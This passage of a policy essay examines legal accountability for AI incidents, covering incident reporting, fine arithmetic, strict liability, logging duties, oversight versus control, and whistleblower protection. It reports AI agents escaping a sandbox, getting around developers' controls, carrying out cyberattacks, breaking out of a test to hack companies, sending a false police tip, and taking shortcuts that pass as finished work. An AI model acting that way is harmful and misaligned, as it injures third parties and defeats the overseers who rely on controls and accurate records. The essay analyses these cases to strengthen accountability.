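LawAI wants California to fix several of these gaps. Developers would have to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model and any case in which a model got around their controls, whether or not harm followed. Companies can observe these events, so they would not need to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and keep the evidence for five years, and the state could compel them to hand over records. California's governor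 has already ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if doing so saves more than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a violation causes harm h and the authorities detect it with probability p. For the expected penalty to be at least as large as the harm, the fine F must satisfy:

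p × F ≥ h, so F ≥ h/p

If the chance of detection is 2%, the fine for a violation that causes $1 million of harm would have to be $50 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is $20,000, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in every 21 minutes.

The 2% is an assumption, but the fine needed to deter a harm depends on how visible the harm is. If victims or researchers expose half of all attacks on outside companies, a $2 million fine is enough to deter an attack that does $1 million of harm. A single maximum fine therefore deters visible harms much better than hidden ones.

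The same arithmetic applies when a company decides whether to report an incident it has found in its own logs. If reporting would cost $5 million in legal bills and lost customers, and outsiders have a 2% chance of discovering the incident later, the fine for silence has to be more than $250 million for reporting to be cheaper.

The threat of a $50 million fine means little to a small company that can't pay it. Larger fines also give companies more reason to destroy evidence, which further lowers the chance of detection. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages in private lawsuits would rarely be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. If punitive damages are nine times the compensation, the company pays ten times the harm in total, which is enough to deter it only if the chance of detection is at least 10%.

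A missing record is often easier to penalise than a hidden harm, because an inspector who asks for a log quickly finds out whether it exists. If proper logs cost a company $200,000 a year and inspectors visit one company in ten each year, a fine of $2 million is enough to make skipping the logs unprofitable, however rarely anyone would have discovered the harm itself. This is probably the best argument for logging laws. But a quick check won't reveal whether the log is accurate, and the law works only if there is a company to inspect.

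### Changing who has to prove what

*Strict liability* makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if the company was careful. A victim does not have to show what the developer knew or why the model acted as it did, which is often the hardest evidence to get. But strict liability does not help victims discover the harm and link it to a particular company, which they must still do to win a case. RubyGems could not do so for four months, and someone whose colleague secretly makes nude images of them may never do so.

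Critics object that strict liability makes developers pay for harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. This objection is reasonable for open-weight models, whose developers can't see or stop later uses, but weaker for agents that a company runs on its own servers, because the company controls both the agents and the logs. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Californian proposal that would instead have protected developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. It also expresses doubt that state attorneys general and courts have the technical knowledge to handle such disputes.

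Courts can also presume that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn that without such help, people may find decisions made with AI "effectively uncontestable" unless they have special access or expertise. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, courts similarly presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.

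A broad presumption would encourage companies to keep everything, including private conversations that they have good reasons to delete. It could also punish a company for lacking a record that hardly anyone keeps, such as a model's activations. Both problems are smaller if the presumption applies only to records that a law or published standard required the company to keep. Forged records are a harder problem, because a company with a complete but false log would escape the presumption.

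Another proposal is to penalise near misses, such as an agent that escapes its sandbox but does no damage. If only one escape in 50 causes harm, a law that penalises only harm does not cover the other 49, even though they are warnings. One objection is that engineers will stop recording near misses if they expect a fine for each one. Aviation regulators address this by shielding people from some penalties when they report their own mistakes, and LawAI suggests a similar arrangement for AI companies in Europe. The best compromise is probably to protect companies that report near misses and fine those that conceal them.

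### Whether unreadable AI undermines accountability

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy" and list similar cases from 2026. In one, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of a test that another organisation was running and hacked several companies.

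A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, according to Just Security. Server logs can show what an AI agent did, but investigators may need its written reasoning to establish anything like a state of mind.

An AI agent can't be guilty of a crime under current law. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that legal duties apply to persons, which AI agents are not. A court would want to know what the people at the company intended or ignored, and it could learn much of that from emails, security alerts and witnesses. It can also hold someone responsible for a machine, such as a factory boiler that explodes, even if nobody can read the machine's workings.

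An agent's reasoning still matters in law because it can show what the people responsible should have known. If an agent writes for two weeks about breaking into another company and its developer does nothing, a prosecutor has evidence of recklessness. If the agent reasons in a form nobody can read, the developer can more plausibly claim it had no warning. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case for applying the main US anti-hacking law to the 2026 incidents, but courts would first have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins.

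O'Keefe and Winter's argument is therefore strong where the law requires proof of fault. It is weaker under strict liability, where a victim can win without showing what anyone knew. Courts could also treat the decision to run an unmonitorable agent as careless in itself, though they would need to judge how much monitoring was feasible. Readable reasoning isn't always reliable evidence. Anthropic's agent reasoned its way to the false conclusion that real systems were part of a simulation, and a court that accepted this reasoning might excuse too much.

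### Who reads the records

A law that requires logs doesn't ensure that anyone understands them. Suppose a company's agent takes 2,000 recorded actions a day. Six months of logs would contain about 365,000 entries, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take one person roughly 1,000 hours, more than half a working year. Ten seconds is rarely long enough to judge whether an action was sensible.

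In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied how people do this work. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests programming agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. The scientists ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the outputs, logs and failures. Some results looked finished, but closer inspection showed that the agent had taken a shortcut, lined up the data wrongly or compared it with a faulty reference.

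Passi and Singh describe three kinds of supervision: setting an agent's task and permissions before it starts, watching it work, and reconstructing its actions afterwards. Each requires people to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and step in early enough. For example, a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones because people stop expecting mistakes.

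This evidence comes from one laboratory, so it can't show how often supervision fails elsewhere. But these scientists were experts who had designed the tasks themselves and whose job was to look for errors. An office worker who has to approve an agent's actions between meetings will probably do worse. Passi and Singh warn that such workers become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. They recommend that organisations using agents secure rights to incident records and independent review, and give supervisors enough time and authority to do the job.

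*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates two things that laws often combine as "human oversight". *Control* means technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, such as a block on deleting files. *Oversight* means reviewing what happened after the fact, or setting the rules and incentives for next time. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it is connected to some form of control. OpenAI's security alert in June detected the agents' activity but led to no lasting halt, so it did not prevent the July attack.

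By these definitions, most logging and reporting laws provide oversight. Their value depends on whether a reviewer can work out from the log what happened, and Manheim and Homewood say people often assume that reviewers can. Inspectors with the full log, suitable tools and enough staff might be able to, but a regulator who receives a two-paragraph summary can't.

### Outsiders and staff

Companies already give some outsiders more access than any American law requires, but the companies set the terms. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report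 had understated the acceleration.

METR could correct Anthropic's account only because it had access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because publishing everything could make the race between companies worse. But other experts can't check METR's estimate without the redacted evidence. Letting a government body read the full version in confidence would solve part of this problem, since METR would no longer be the only outsider to have seen the evidence.

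Access to documents may also be too narrow. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack and found no mention of activations or interpretability. OpenAI had also withdrawn the main model by then. A rule on preserving evidence should therefore cover the model as well as its logs, although current tools for reading a model's activations would probably reveal little about such a complicated episode.

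Employees can tell outsiders about things that left no public trace, such as a warning that managers ignored or a test that nobody ran, but they risk their jobs by doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

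The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The published accounts don't show who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher could break one while trying to improve safety. But colleagues who believe the researchers' version may become more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if OpenAI's version is correct. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR, so laws that rely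 on outside assessments could usefully extend the protection to employees who report to them.

Arms control treaties depend heavily on whether the activity they forbid leaves traces. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gases that instruments detect thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore provides for a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. Most of the network is running even though the treaty has not yet come into force, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Work on biological weapons, by contrast, can take place in an ordinary-looking laboratory with equipment that also makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable network and no routine inspections, and negotiations to add checks collapsed in 2001. The Soviet Union signed the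 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme who defected in 1989.
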